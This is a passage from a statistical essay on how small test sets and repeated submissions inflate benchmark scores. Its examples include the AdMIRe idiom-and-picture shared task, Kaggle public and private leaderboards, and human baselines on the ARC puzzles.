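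| Submissions | Expected gain if r = 0 | If r = 0.6 | If r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 points | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 5 | 13.0 | 8.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 17.2 | 10.9 | 5.4 |
| 20 | 20.9 | 13.2 | 6.6 |

A correlation of 0.6 is realistic even for systems from different research groups. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers in pairs. On average, one classifier was right and the other wrong on 15% of the images, against 38% if their mistakes had been independent. That is about 40% as often, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. The correlation is probably higher among five versions of one team's system.

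The calculation assumes that the submissions are equally good. If one is much better than the rest, it will usually win on merit and its score will be less inflated. A team that uses each score to design its next submission can gain more than one that prepares its submissions in advance. According to Mania and colleagues, with k submissions and n items, the error grows roughly as √((log k)/n) for systems chosen in advance, but a simple strategy that exploits the feedback can raise it to √(k/n). *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a leaderboard that limits this feedback by updating a team's score only when a submission clearly beats its previous best.

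The same selection happens again when organisers announce a winner. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated that luck had inflated the top scores on 14 language-model benchmarks by between 0.09 and 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, they estimated an inflation of 0.9 points for the two models tied at 79.2%. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. To check their method, they picked the leader on half of a benchmark's tasks and rescored it on the other half. Their correction reduced the average error in the leader's score from 2.4 points to 0.7.

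Xu and colleagues show that this inflation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. For the five independent submissions above, organisers would need about 630 items to bring the expected gain below 2 points.

Some leaderboards have received far more entries than a shared task would. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC Prize, a competition in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024. If 10,000 independent systems all had a long-run accuracy of 50%, we would expect the best score to be about 69%. The real inflation was presumably much smaller, since many entries must have been similar.

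When a team picks the highest-scoring of many versions, some of the gain is luck, but some can come from finding a better model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, which rates models by people's votes between pairs of answers, and reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. In a simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 Arena points. The simulated variants differed in real skill, so some of those points came from finding a better model.

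### A fall shared by every team

All the teams face the same test items, so one unlucky draw of items lowers their scores together. If 20 teams all score lower on the test split than on the training split, their results are therefore not 20 independent pieces of evidence that the test is harder.

The design effect for grouped items applies here to teams. If each team's test score has a standard error of SE, and any two scores have a correlation of r, the average over k teams has this standard error:

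SE × √(r + (1 − r)/k)

Suppose 20 teams each have a long-run accuracy of 75% and are tested on 15 items. If their scores were independent, the average would have a standard error of 2.5 points. If the correlation between teams' scores is 0.6, the standard error is 8.8 points, so the 20 teams give about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. More teams would hardly help, because at that correlation the standard error can't fall below 8.7 points. The chance that all 20 teams score below their long-run accuracy is about one in a million with independent scores, but roughly 8% at a correlation of 0.6.

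Language models may share even more of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that accurate models do so more than weak ones. This doesn't measure how often models fail on the same items, but it suggests that many errors occur because something in the item misleads several models. The best teams in a shared task often build on similar models, so a few misleading items could lower all their scores.

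*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) reports such a fall. The competition asked teams to improve software agents that carry out industrial maintenance tasks, with 11 public tasks for development and 11 hidden ones for the final evaluation. In the planning part, the average score across 20 teams fell from 54.0% on the public tasks to 42.7% on the hidden ones.

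Chance alone could have produced the 11-point average fall across 20 teams in the planning part. Every team had to use the same language model and could change little more than the prompt, so their results must have been closely correlated. With 11 public and 11 hidden tasks and accuracies near 50%, one team's gap has a standard error of about 21 points. The average over 20 teams would have a standard error of about 17 points if the correlation were 0.6, and about 10 points if it were 0.2. There are two other plausible causes: the organisers carried forward each team's best public submission, and they drew the hidden tasks from types of equipment that the teams had not seen. In the execution part, the average over 13 teams fell by only 1.4 points.

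A muscle ultrasound competition had larger sets, with 103 public and 206 private images. *Frame geometry, fascicle extrapolation and leaderboard overfitting in muscle ultrasound* (2026) reports larger errors on the private images for every entry it lists. Most entries' errors rose by 0.027 to 0.048, from roughly 0.24 to 0.38 on the public images, while the weakest entry's error hardly changed. Several entries are variants of one program, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated systems would be. Harder private images and tuning to the public ones would each produce this pattern.

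### Comparing two teams on the same items

Shared items make it harder to tell whether a test set is difficult, but they make it easier to tell which of two teams is better, because subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the luck they share. Miller gives the formula for the noise that remains:

standard error of the difference = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If two teams each have 75% accuracy and their item scores have a correlation of 0.6, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of 10.0 points when both answer the same 15 items. The standard error rises to 15.8 points when each team answers a different set of 15. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 shared questions when the correlation is 0.5. Without shared questions, the same calculation gives about 1,450.

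Fifteen items are still very few for ranking teams. Only items that one team gets right and the other gets wrong help show which team is better. If two teams are equally good, each of these items is equally likely to go to either team. A result of five to none would then occur by chance 6.3% of the time, counting both directions, and six to none 3.1% of the time. At the usual 5% threshold, a team therefore needs a lead of at least six items out of 15, or 40 percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant.

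### How large a drop can a small test set reveal?

Statistical power is the chance that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference.

Suppose a solver's long-run accuracy is 70% on the training source and 60% on the test source, and each split has n items. The gap has a standard error of √((0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4)/n), or √(0.45/n). An observed gap counts as significant if it is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, or 2.80 in total:

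0.10 = 2.80 × √(0.45/n)

n = 2.80² × 0.45/0.10² ≈ 353

A slightly more careful calculation, which sets the threshold as if both accuracies were equal, gives 356. Organisers would therefore need about 355 items in each split to detect a drop from 70% to 60%. Detecting a drop half as large, to 65%, would take almost 1,400 items per split. If the training split were infinitely large, the test split would need about 190 items to detect the 10-point drop.

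With 70 training items and 15 test items, the power to detect that drop is only about 12%, so a non-significant gap is almost no evidence that the two splits are equally hard. A significant gap would overstate the real drop, because the observed gap must be at least 26 points, more than two and a half times the real drop, to pass the threshold.

With 15 test items, the solver's accuracy has to drop by about 36 points for the drop to be statistically significant 80% of the time. This figure comes from the binomial distribution and assumes a training split so large that the solver's accuracy on its source is certain to be 75%. If the test source is equally hard, the solver gets seven or fewer of the 15 items right 1.7% of the time, and eight or fewer 5.7% of the time. A two-sided significance test allows 2.5% in each direction, so the drop is significant only if the solver gets seven or fewer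 right, a score of 47% or lower. It would score that low 80% of the time if its long-run accuracy on the test source were about 39%, which is 36 points below 75%. With only 70 training items, the drop has to be slightly larger.

*On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2022) reports similar figures for comparing two systems. When people rate each output as adequate or inadequate, the smallest measurable difference is 37.9 points with ten ratings, 13.4 with 100 and 4.3 with 1,000. These are thresholds for significance, so a test would miss a real difference exactly at the threshold about half the time.

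### Public and private leaderboards

Kaggle competitions provide a lot of evidence on how much two test scores for the same system differ. Kaggle usually splits a competition's test items at random into a public and a private set. Teams see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. A team can tune its system to the public set, much as it can to training data, but the two sets normally come from the same source.

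Roelofs and colleagues analysed 120 Kaggle competitions, almost all with at least 1,000 submissions. Accuracy was the measure in 34 of them. For each of these, they averaged the difference between public and private accuracy over all submissions. Most averages were between −2 and +2 points and were spread fairly evenly around zero, as chance would predict. Five competitions had larger differences, with public scores above private ones. In one, the organisers had not divided the items at random. The other four had small test sets, or sets that were small in effect:

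| Competition | Public items | Private items |
|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings (from only seven people) | 1,745 | 2,313 |
| Review sentiment | 400 | 100 |
| Korean machine-learning month | 209 | 209 |
| Recognising text in images | 90 | 210 |

In the last three, chance alone gives the gap a standard error of up to 5 or 6 points. Averaging over thousands of submissions doesn't remove this error, because they are all scored on the same split of the items. The appendix by Roelofs and colleagues lists another sentiment competition, with just 50 public and 50 private items, that was not among the five. Its absence is unsurprising, since a noisy gap is sometimes small.

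Roelofs and colleagues concluded that tuning to the public set had done little harm, typically less than one point of accuracy even among the best submissions. They suggested 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum to protect against this harm. Most of their competitions had thousands of test items, so the result is weak evidence that such tuning is harmless in a shared task with 15.

*The Ladder* reports that in a photo-rating competition with 3,600 public and 8,400 private items, the 50 leading submissions tended to score slightly better on the private set. This does not necessarily mean they avoided overfitting, because the 50 were chosen by private score, which favours submissions that were lucky on that set.

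More recently, Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, found that the average change between public and private scores in a typical Kaggle competition was about 5–10% of the range of public scores. Their measure ignores the direction of each change, so it would be above zero even if luck were the only cause. One very bad submission also widens the range, which makes every change look smaller. The exceptions are easier to interpret. Bönisch and Losaria attribute a very large discrepancy in a brain tumour competition to its dataset of only about 310 samples, on which models did hardly better than guessing. In a contest to forecast Walmart's sales, many teams multiplied their forecasts by 1.02 to 1.05 because sales had been rising. This improved their public scores but hurt their private ones, because sales stopped rising in the private period. A larger test set from the same private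 period would not have removed that gap.

Even a small change in scores can matter if the leading systems are close together. Varoquaux and Cheplygina (2022), in *Machine learning for medical imaging*, examined eight Kaggle competitions and compared the spread of differences between public and private scores with the winner's lead over the system at the top-10% mark. In five competitions, the spread was larger than the lead. In a sixth, scores fell from public to private by more than the lead. Only two winners had a lead larger than the noise.

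Rankings are less stable on smaller private sets. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes a document-search leaderboard with 5,793 public queries and 45 private ones. When the organisers resampled the queries, the public leader's rank varied more on the private set, where the leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the measure. In a more extreme case, reported in *Machine Learning Applications in Head and Neck Radiation Oncology*, one team led the public board with a perfect score of 1.0 for ranking patients by whether their tumours were linked to a virus, then came last on the private board with 0.52, when guessing would score about 0.5. The organisers suspect overfitting, but the leader of any small public board is also likely to have been lucky, so some drop was to be expected.

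Patel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.13 between the public and hidden execution scores of 13 teams, and concluded that the public scores carried no information about the hidden ones. There is too little data to support that conclusion, since the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.5. Low correlations are also normal with 11 tasks. If the teams' long-run accuracies had a standard deviation of 5 points and their errors were correlated at 0.6, the expected correlation between public and hidden scores would be about 0.2.

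## What happened when systems scored on 15 items were scored again on 100?

AdMIRe, the SemEval-2025 task on pictures and idioms, shows how far off a score from a very small test set can be. Pickard and colleagues published two scores for many systems, one on 15 items and one on 100. Most scores fell on the larger set, a few by far more than chance in the selection of items would suggest.

### The test set and the extended set

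AdMIRe has 70 training, 15 development and 15 test items in English, and 32, 10 and 13 in Portuguese. Each expression comes with five pictures, of which two show its idiomatic meaning, two show its literal meaning and one shows neither. The main score is the share of items for which a system ranks the right picture first, so guessing gives 20%. A second score, used to break ties, gives 3 points for the best picture and 1 for the second best, each divided by log₂(rank + 1), so a perfect ranking scores 3.63.

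The organisers randomly chose one of each expression's two sentences for the original data and used the other in the extended evaluation set, which covers all 100 English and 55 Portuguese expressions. "Elbow grease", for example, has its idiomatic meaning in the training data and its literal meaning in the extended set. The five pictures stay the same, but a different one is correct. So 70 of the 100 English extended items reuse expressions and pictures that teams had already seen with a labelled answer.

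### How the scores changed

Twelve teams in the main English competition have both scores. They averaged 76% on the test set and 62% on the extended set, and 11 of the 12 did worse on the extended set. Eight Portuguese teams averaged 72% and 55%, and six of them did worse. The table shows the leading teams.

| Team | Test set | Extended set | Chance of at least this test score |
|---|---|---|---|
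| PALI-NLP, English | 93% | 83% | 25% |
| dutir914, English | 93% | 79% | 15% |
| AlexUNLP-NB, English | 93% | 72% | 5% |
| AIMA, English | 87% | 48% | 0.2% |
| daalft, English | 87% | 81% | 44% |
| PoliTo, English | 87% | 75% | 24% |
| HiTZ-Ixa, Portuguese | 100% | 45% | 0.004% |
| dutir914, Portuguese | 92% | 69% | 6% |
| Zhoumou, Portuguese | 85% | 67% | 15% |
| daalft, Portuguese | 77% | 56% | 11% |
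| PALI-NLP, Portuguese | 69% | 76% | 83% |

The small and extended test sets ranked the teams in roughly the same order in English, with a rank correlation of 0.78, but in Portuguese the correlation was only 0.33. There, HiTZ-Ixa dropped from first place to seventh, and PALI-NLP rose from fifth to first. On the small Portuguese set, HiTZ-Ixa had got all 13 items right and PALI-NLP had got nine, a difference of only four items. If two equally good systems differed on four items, one of them would get all four right 12.5% of the time. On the extended set, PALI-NLP got 42 of the 55 items right and HiTZ-Ixa got 25.

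AdMIRe also had a second subtask, in which systems choose the last picture of a three-picture story. Its test set had five items and its extended set had 30. From the test set to the extended set, the team daalft fell from 60% to 23%, and PALI-NLP rose from 60% to 93%. Pickard and colleagues call the measured performance "somewhat volatile" and attribute this to the small development and test sets. They also say PALI-NLP was more stable, even though its score changed by 33 points.

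### Which falls could be chance?

The last column of the table treats the extended score as the system's long-run accuracy and asks how often such a system would do at least as well on the small test set. For AlexUNLP-NB, that means 14 or 15 right out of 15 at an accuracy of 72%:

15 × 0.72¹⁴ × 0.28 + 0.72¹⁵ = 4.2% + 0.7% ≈ 5%

Among 20 pairs of scores, we would expect one result at the 5% level from luck alone, so luck could explain the scores of the three English teams that tied at 93%. All three extended scores lie inside the exact interval for 14 out of 15, which runs from 68% to almost 100%. For the nine pairs not in the table, the chance is at least 7%.

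That leaves AIMA and HiTZ-Ixa. Both are slightly less surprising than the column suggests, because the extended scores contain some luck too. The check that Roelofs and colleagues used on Kaggle competitions accounts for this by scattering a system's mistakes at random over both sets. It can also account for the number of teams and each team's choice among five submissions.

| Chance of so large a fall | AIMA, English | HiTZ-Ixa, Portuguese |
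|---|---|---|
| For one team with one submission | 0.45% | 0.017% |
| For at least one of 20 pairs of scores | 8.5% | 0.34% |
| Same, if each test score is the best of five independent tries | 36% | 1.7% |

The last row overstates the effect of chance, because a team's five submissions are usually versions of one system and some teams probably made fewer than five. The true figure should lie between the last two rows. AIMA's fall of 39 points could therefore be the unluckiest result in a large group, although other evidence suggests another cause as well. HiTZ-Ixa's fall is hard to explain by chance alone.

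### Systems that had learned the other answer

The extended set can mislead a system trained on the task's data. If the system has learned to match "elbow grease" with the picture of someone working hard, it will choose that picture again when the sentence is about actual grease. An untrained system, one not fitted to the task's data, has not learned this pairing.

AIMA's system was vulnerable to this problem. It first decides whether the expression is idiomatic or literal, using a classifier trained partly on AdMIRe (Rasouli, Sadraiye and colleagues, 2025, *AIMA at SemEval-2025 Task 1*). The classifier was right on 99% of the training items, 80% of the development items, 93% of the test items and 74% of the extended items. A wrong decision at this step usually leads to the wrong picture. These figures come from a second version, which the team did not submit, but the submitted version presumably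 used the same classifier. The second version scored 65% on the test set and 50% on the extended set. Rasouli and colleagues take this as a sign that it generalises better than the submitted version, but the two versions differ by two items out of 100 on the extended set.

Experiments by the team dutir914 give a more direct comparison, because they include the same model with and without further training. In *dutir914 at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. Without further training, CLIP scored 47% on the English test set and 46% on the extended set. After it was trained on the AdMIRe data and on extra pictures of idioms that the team had generated, it scored 93% on the test set but still 46% on the extended set.

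Luck is a poor explanation for this, since a system with 46% accuracy would get 14 or more out of 15 right only about once in 6,000 tries. The team tried several versions, and it cites the model's test results when describing its choice of two passes through the training data, which suggests that those results influenced the choice. But it would have had to try far more versions than it reports for luck to explain the score.

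Wang and colleagues suggest that their extra training data contained too many idiomatic examples. That doesn't fit the test result very well, because the model made only one mistake on the 15 test items and so got at least six of the seven literal ones right.

The score of 46 would fit better if the model had learned answers to the training expressions. Suppose the trained model got 93% of the 30 extended items with development and test expressions right, which is 28 items. It must then have got only 18 of the 70 items with training expressions right, or 26%. Without training, it would have got about 32 of those 70. A model that often picked the picture it had learned for the other sense could easily score that low.

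Anyone with the system's outputs could test this by scoring the three groups of expressions in the extended set separately. If learned answers are the cause, the score should be low on the 70 training expressions but not on the other 30. If the model cannot handle new sentences, the score should be low on all three groups. None of the published results give this breakdown.

Pickard and colleagues also suspect overfitting, since some models tuned on the training data did not hold up well on the extended set. They see the set's shared expressions as a possible advantage. These expressions reveal memorised answers, which helps show whether a system understands the sentence. They are less useful for estimating its score on 100 new expressions, because a system that had memorised the training items would do better on new expressions than its extended score suggests.

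### Untrained systems fell too

Fitting cannot explain every fall in score. *HiTZ-Ixa at SemEval-2025 Task 1* (Yeginbergen, Sanchez-Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that won in Portuguese as a publicly available model with a simple prompt and no training on the task. AlexUNLP-NB and daalft didn't train their models on the task either. *PALI-NLP at SemEval 2025 Task 1* (You, Mei and Zhou, 2025) calls its system "training-free", though the prompts contained worked examples. In English, these four teams' scores fell by an average of 13 points, the same as the average for all 12 teams.

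The English test items might simply have been easier. Some teams published scores for untrained models that they ran as comparisons or as parts of a larger system, which makes it possible to check. The first six rows below come from Wang and colleagues. The last two come from Qiu, Hsu and Chersoni (2026), in *LST at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2*, who gave the models written captions instead of pictures. (Their English columns are evidently swapped, to judge by a row copied from the 2025 leaderboard, and the table puts them back.)

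| Untrained system | English test | English extended | Portuguese test | Portuguese extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, lower resolution | 47% | 46% | 62% | 44% |
| CLIP, higher resolution | 47% | 46% | 69% | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, direct answer | 53% | 56% | 69% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B, reasons first | 67% | 53% | 62% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, direct answer | 80% | 80% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B, reasons first | 47% | 64% | 85% | 49% |
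| DeepSeek, captions only | 73% | 58% | 77% | 64% |
| GPT-4o, captions only | 60% | 59% | 77% | 42% |
| Average | 59% | 58% | 73% | 52% |

In English, the two sets look about equally hard for these systems, so the submitted systems' average fall of 13 points probably has more to do with how teams arrived at their entries than with a harder test set. At a correlation of 0.6, picking the best of five submissions on 15 items raises the score by about 8 points, and that gain shrinks to less than half on 100 items.

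In *AlexUNLP-NB at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, Badran, Nawar and El-Makky (2025) tried 28 combinations of models and submitted an ensemble of all of them for English, after it had scored 87% on the 15 development items. The ten combinations they list separately averaged 56% on the training items and 71% on the development items, although they weren't fitted to either. The development items must have been easier for these models, perhaps by luck, so the 87% was probably an overestimate from the start. The ten combinations overlap, though, since seven share one language model and four share one picture model.

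In the Portuguese comparison, by contrast, all eight untrained systems did worse on the extended set, by 21 points on average, so the 13 test items were probably easier for models in general. A single lucky draw of items would be enough to explain this, so the organisers need not have written easier items for the test.

This helps to explain HiTZ-Ixa's perfect score, which Yeginbergen and colleagues put down to "a stroke of luck". If the test items were also 21 points easier for their system, its accuracy on such items would be about 67%, and it would get all 13 right about once in 180 tries. With eight teams and up to five independent submissions each, the chance of at least one perfect score this way is up to 20%. An easy test set and many submissions to choose from could together produce a perfect score, though neither would be likely to do so alone.

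The mix of senses does not explain the difference between HiTZ-Ixa's scores. The Portuguese test set had six idiomatic and seven literal items, while the extended set had 31 and 24. No matter how HiTZ-Ixa's 25 right answers on the extended set were divided between the two senses, the binomial chance of 13 out of 13 on the test set is below one in 21,000.

Yeginbergen and colleagues consider the extended score the better guide, and also combine the two sets. They report 60.0% for English and 58.9% for Portuguese. The Portuguese figure should be 55.9% (38 right out of 68), but this hardly affects their point that the system does about equally well in both languages.

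The daalft team used the test score to guide changes to its Portuguese entry. After poor results on the Portuguese data, Alfter (2025), in *daalft at SemEval-2025 Task 1*, tried adding an explanation step, translating the prompts and using a stronger model to interpret the sentence. The test score rose from 46% to 62%, then 69%, then 77%. On the extended set, the last version scored 56% and the one before it 51%, so the final step may have been a real improvement, but the final test score was about 20 points too high.

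Alfter's caption-only system fell from 67% to 33% in English, and Alfter concludes that the extended set contains harder and more diverse examples. The results of Qiu and colleagues make this doubtful. They used the same model, GPT-4o, on the same captions but asked for the ranking in one step, and their system scored almost the same on both sets (60% and 59%). Alfter's procedure seems to have caused the drop, since it got only 15% of the idiomatic items in the extended set right, which is worse than guessing.

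### What people scored on the extended set

Pickard and colleagues also gave the English extended set to 12 fluent English speakers, all staff or research students at a British university. Each person ranked the pictures for 50 to 75 randomly chosen items, which gave each item seven to nine rankings. On average they put the right picture first 71% of the time. The best person reached 86%. Averaging the rankings for each item gave 83%, the same as PALI-NLP, the best system.

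The best systems of 2025 did about as well as people on this task, and better than the average person. Pickard and colleagues place the average annotator fifth on the extended leaderboard, although the annotator's 71% accuracy alone would rank sixth, just behind AlexUNLP-NB's 72%. The comparison may slightly favour the people, because they skipped any expression whose idiomatic meaning they did not know, while the systems had to answer every item.

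The best person's 86% is also the highest of 12 scores. If all 12 people had a long-run accuracy of 71% and answered about 62 items each, we would still expect the highest score to be about 80%. The top scorer was probably better than average, but perhaps not by 15 points.

Cotigă and Nisioi (2026), in *DCSN-NLP at MWE-2026 AdMIRe 2*, report a newer system that passes that mark, scoring about 90% on the English data. They developed the system on those data, so the figure is not a held-out test score. Three runs with the same setting gave 82%, 90% and 87%.

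The human test doesn't show whether the original test split was harder than the training split. The 71% is an average over all three splits, so it would be the same whether the 15 test expressions were the hardest of the 100 or the easiest. The organisers could score each split separately using the human answers they already have, roughly 120 for the test expressions and 560 for the training expressions.

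Even then, people saw each expression only in the sense that the original split had left out, and the sense can greatly affect difficulty. Alfter's best system was right on 94% of the literal items in the English extended set and 65% of the idiomatic ones. A breakdown of the human scores would show whether one split's expressions and pictures are harder, but an expression that is hard in one sense could be easy in the other.

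### The second edition

The organisers ran the task again for a workshop in March 2026, with much larger test sets. *MWE-2026 Shared Task* (Arslan, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) describes about 60 expressions in each of 15 languages, with one idiomatic and one literal sentence per expression, or about 120 items per language. It presents the new edition as a way to cover more languages and doesn't discuss the small test sets of the first. The organisers also raised the limit on submissions from five to ten, which increases the expected gain from picking the best one, but the larger test sets more than offset this. At 75% accuracy and a correlation of 0.6 between submissions, the expected gain falls from about 9 points with five submissions on 13 items to about 4 points with ten submissions on 120 items.

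Scores were lower overall. The winning team averaged 60% across the 15 languages, and Qiu and colleagues, who came second in the caption-only competition, call the new edition "substantially more challenging" than the first. Brazilian Portuguese is the only language with test items in both editions, and whether its new set looks harder depends on which 2025 score is used for comparison. Qiu and colleagues' combination of three models scored 53% on the new set. Two of those models, DeepSeek and GPT-4o, had each scored 77% on the 13 test items from 2025, which would make the new set look 24 points harder. On the 55 extended items, they had scored 64% and 42%, an average of 53%, which would make the new set look no harder.

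## Can people who attempt the items show which set is harder?

People who have never seen either split can help show whether a low test score comes from hard items or a weak system. If 20 travellers get 90% of the railway training questions right but only 75% of the test questions, the test questions are probably harder. If they score 90% on both splits, the system's 30-point drop needs another explanation.

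Using people's scores to tell which set is harder assumes that the people who attempt each set are equally able, follow the same instructions and make the same effort. If commuters attempted one set and tourists the other, the difference in scores would mostly reflect the difference between the two groups. Allowing a second attempt on only one set would also create a gap in scores, as would always giving the test questions last, when people are tired.

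Published human scores often come without the details needed to check this. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed 101 reports on tests for models that handle images and text, of which 49 gave a human baseline but only one stated a time limit for the participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and their working conditions.

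### The ARC puzzles

The largest comparison of this kind used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle, or task, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC has 400 training tasks and 400 public evaluation tasks, and people had long believed the evaluation tasks were harder.

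In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) tested this belief on workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They analysed results from 783 people on the training tasks and 946 on the evaluation tasks. Most people received five tasks drawn at random from one of the sets. About 12 people attempted each training task and ten attempted each evaluation task. They had three attempts per task and learned after each one whether it was right. Everyone earned $10, plus a $1 bonus if they had solved one randomly chosen task and described the solution adequately.

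| | Training tasks | Evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Solved within two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Solved within three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Standard deviation between tasks, three attempts | 21.5 points | 22.8 points |
| Tasks that everyone solved | 74 | 22 |
| Tasks that nobody solved | 5 | 5 |
| Average time per attempt | 4 min 19 s | 6 min 39 s |
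| People who left early | 90 | 242 |

The gap after three attempts is 12 points. Its standard error follows from the spread between tasks:

√(21.5²/400 + 22.8²/400) ≈ 1.57 points

Dividing 12 by 1.57 gives roughly the reported test result, t(798) = 7.67, where 798 is the number of tasks minus two. Because the test uses tasks as its unit, the result means that the gap is much too large to be an accident of which tasks landed in which set. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 9 to 15 points. The evaluation tasks therefore come from a harder source.

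Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the lower scores on evaluation tasks, since people spent longer on them than on training tasks. Some of the extra time went into drawing, because evaluation answers have 235 cells on average and training answers have 136. But people also spent more time pausing. LeGris and colleagues found that, on tasks people eventually solved, pauses of at least five seconds between actions totaled 1 minute 37 seconds per attempt for evaluation tasks and 1 minute 6 seconds for training tasks.

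### Different people, and people who left

The study's main weakness is that different people attempted each set, in separate phases. The training group was 60% male and the evaluation group 51%. This difference may not affect puzzle scores, but one that large would rarely arise by chance in groups of this size, so the groups were probably not drawn at random from the same pool.

The rules also changed during the training phase. The first 241 people had to do ten tasks instead of five, and the first 340 could submit the same wrong grid twice, which wasted an attempt. Both early rules would tend to lower the training scores and so make the gap look smaller. Wasted attempts cannot affect first-attempt scores, where the gap was also 12 points.

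A more serious problem is that 11% of the training group and 26% of the evaluation group left early. To see how much this could matter, LeGris and colleagues took everyone who had completed fewer than five tasks and counted their missing tasks first as failures, then as successes. Under these two assumptions, the training average is 73.3% or 77.2%, and the evaluation average is 55.9% or 68.9%. Even the lower training average is 4.4 points above the higher evaluation average.

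That margin is a little too large, because the calculation fills each person's record only up to five tasks, and some people in the training group had been assigned ten. LeGris and colleagues report that 7.5% of all assigned training tasks are missing. Counting all of these as failures would lower the training average to about 76.2% × 0.925, or 70.5%, which is still above 68.9%. This scenario is also unlikely, because everyone who left the training phase would have had to fail their remaining tasks while everyone who left the evaluation phase solved theirs. People who are struggling seem more likely to give up, in which case the real gap is larger than 12 points.

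These bounds cover only missing answers, not any difference in ability between the two groups. Still, each group had hundreds of people, and the website and pay were the same, so a difference in ability large enough to account for 12 points seems unlikely.

LeGris and colleagues suspect that the evaluation tasks are harder because their rules are harder to infer, for example when a rule involves laying one part of the grid over another, but they did not establish the cause. Larger grids do not seem to be the reason, since grid size was only weakly correlated with accuracy (−0.16 on the training tasks and −0.02 on the evaluation tasks).

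### More people or more tasks?

The ARC study had 400 tasks in each set. If the evaluation set had contained only 15 tasks with the same spread of difficulty, the standard error of the gap would have been:

√(21.5²/400 + 22.8²/15) ≈ 6.0 points

A gap of 12 points is 2.0 standard errors, below the threshold of about 2.1 needed for significance with so few tasks. If the true gap were 12 points, the study would therefore have found a significant difference slightly less than half the time.

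Recruiting more people would not have helped much. The spread of 22.8 points has two parts: real differences in difficulty between tasks, and noise from having only about ten people per task. To separate them, let τ² be the variance of the real difficulties. A single answer that is right 64.2% of the time has a variance of 0.642 × 0.358, or 0.230. With 10.3 people per task, the variance between the observed task averages should be:

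τ² + (0.230 − τ²)/10.3 = 0.228²

Solving this gives τ ≈ 0.18, so the real difficulties have a standard deviation of about 18 points. Adding people reduces only the second term. The table shows the standard error of the gap for different numbers of evaluation tasks and people, with the training results held fixed.

| Evaluation tasks | 10 people per task | 100 people per task | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|
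| 15 | 6.0 points | 4.9 points | 4.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 400 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Collecting 500 attempts on 50 tasks gives a more precise answer than collecting 1,500 on 15. Even with unlimited people, a study with 15 evaluation tasks would miss the 12-point gap about a third of the time. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* describes the same limit for psychology experiments in general. As the number of participants grows, power usually approaches a ceiling set by the sample of stimuli, which can be low.

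The limit applies to conclusions about the source. Organisers who only want to know whether these 15 tasks are harder than the training tasks can treat the tasks as fixed, and then adding people reduces the standard error. If all attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 3.7 points with ten people per task and 1.3 points with 100.

Psychologists have often treated results for particular items as if they held for the larger set the items came from. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, describe the usual mistake of averaging each participant's responses over all the words or faces and then testing only whether the result would hold for other participants. This produces too many false positives, because the effect may occur only with those particular words or faces. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond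 to Samples of Stimuli* recommends repeating such experiments with new stimuli as well as new people, and often with more stimuli than before, which for a shared task means writing more test items.

### The same people on both sets

A stronger design is to give the same people items from both sets, shuffled together, without telling them which set each item comes from. An unusually able or careless person then affects both scores. Practice and tiredness are spread over both sets, and people can't try harder on the test items because they don't know which ones those are.

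Suppose k people each attempt all n₁ training items and all n₂ test items. If the items vary equally in both sets, the average gap has this variance:

τ²(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) + ω²/k + (ε²/k)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here τ² is again the variance in difficulty between items, ω² is the variance between people in how much harder they find the test set, and ε² is the remaining noise in a single answer. General ability does not appear because taking the difference between a person's two scores removes it. If a separate group of k people took each set, ability would add twice its variance divided by k.

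As k grows, only the term with τ² remains. With AdMIRe's 70 training items and 15 test items, and difficulties as varied as ARC's, that term alone gives a standard error of 5.1 points. Even with thousands of people, a gap smaller than about 10 points could not be significant evidence of a harder source.

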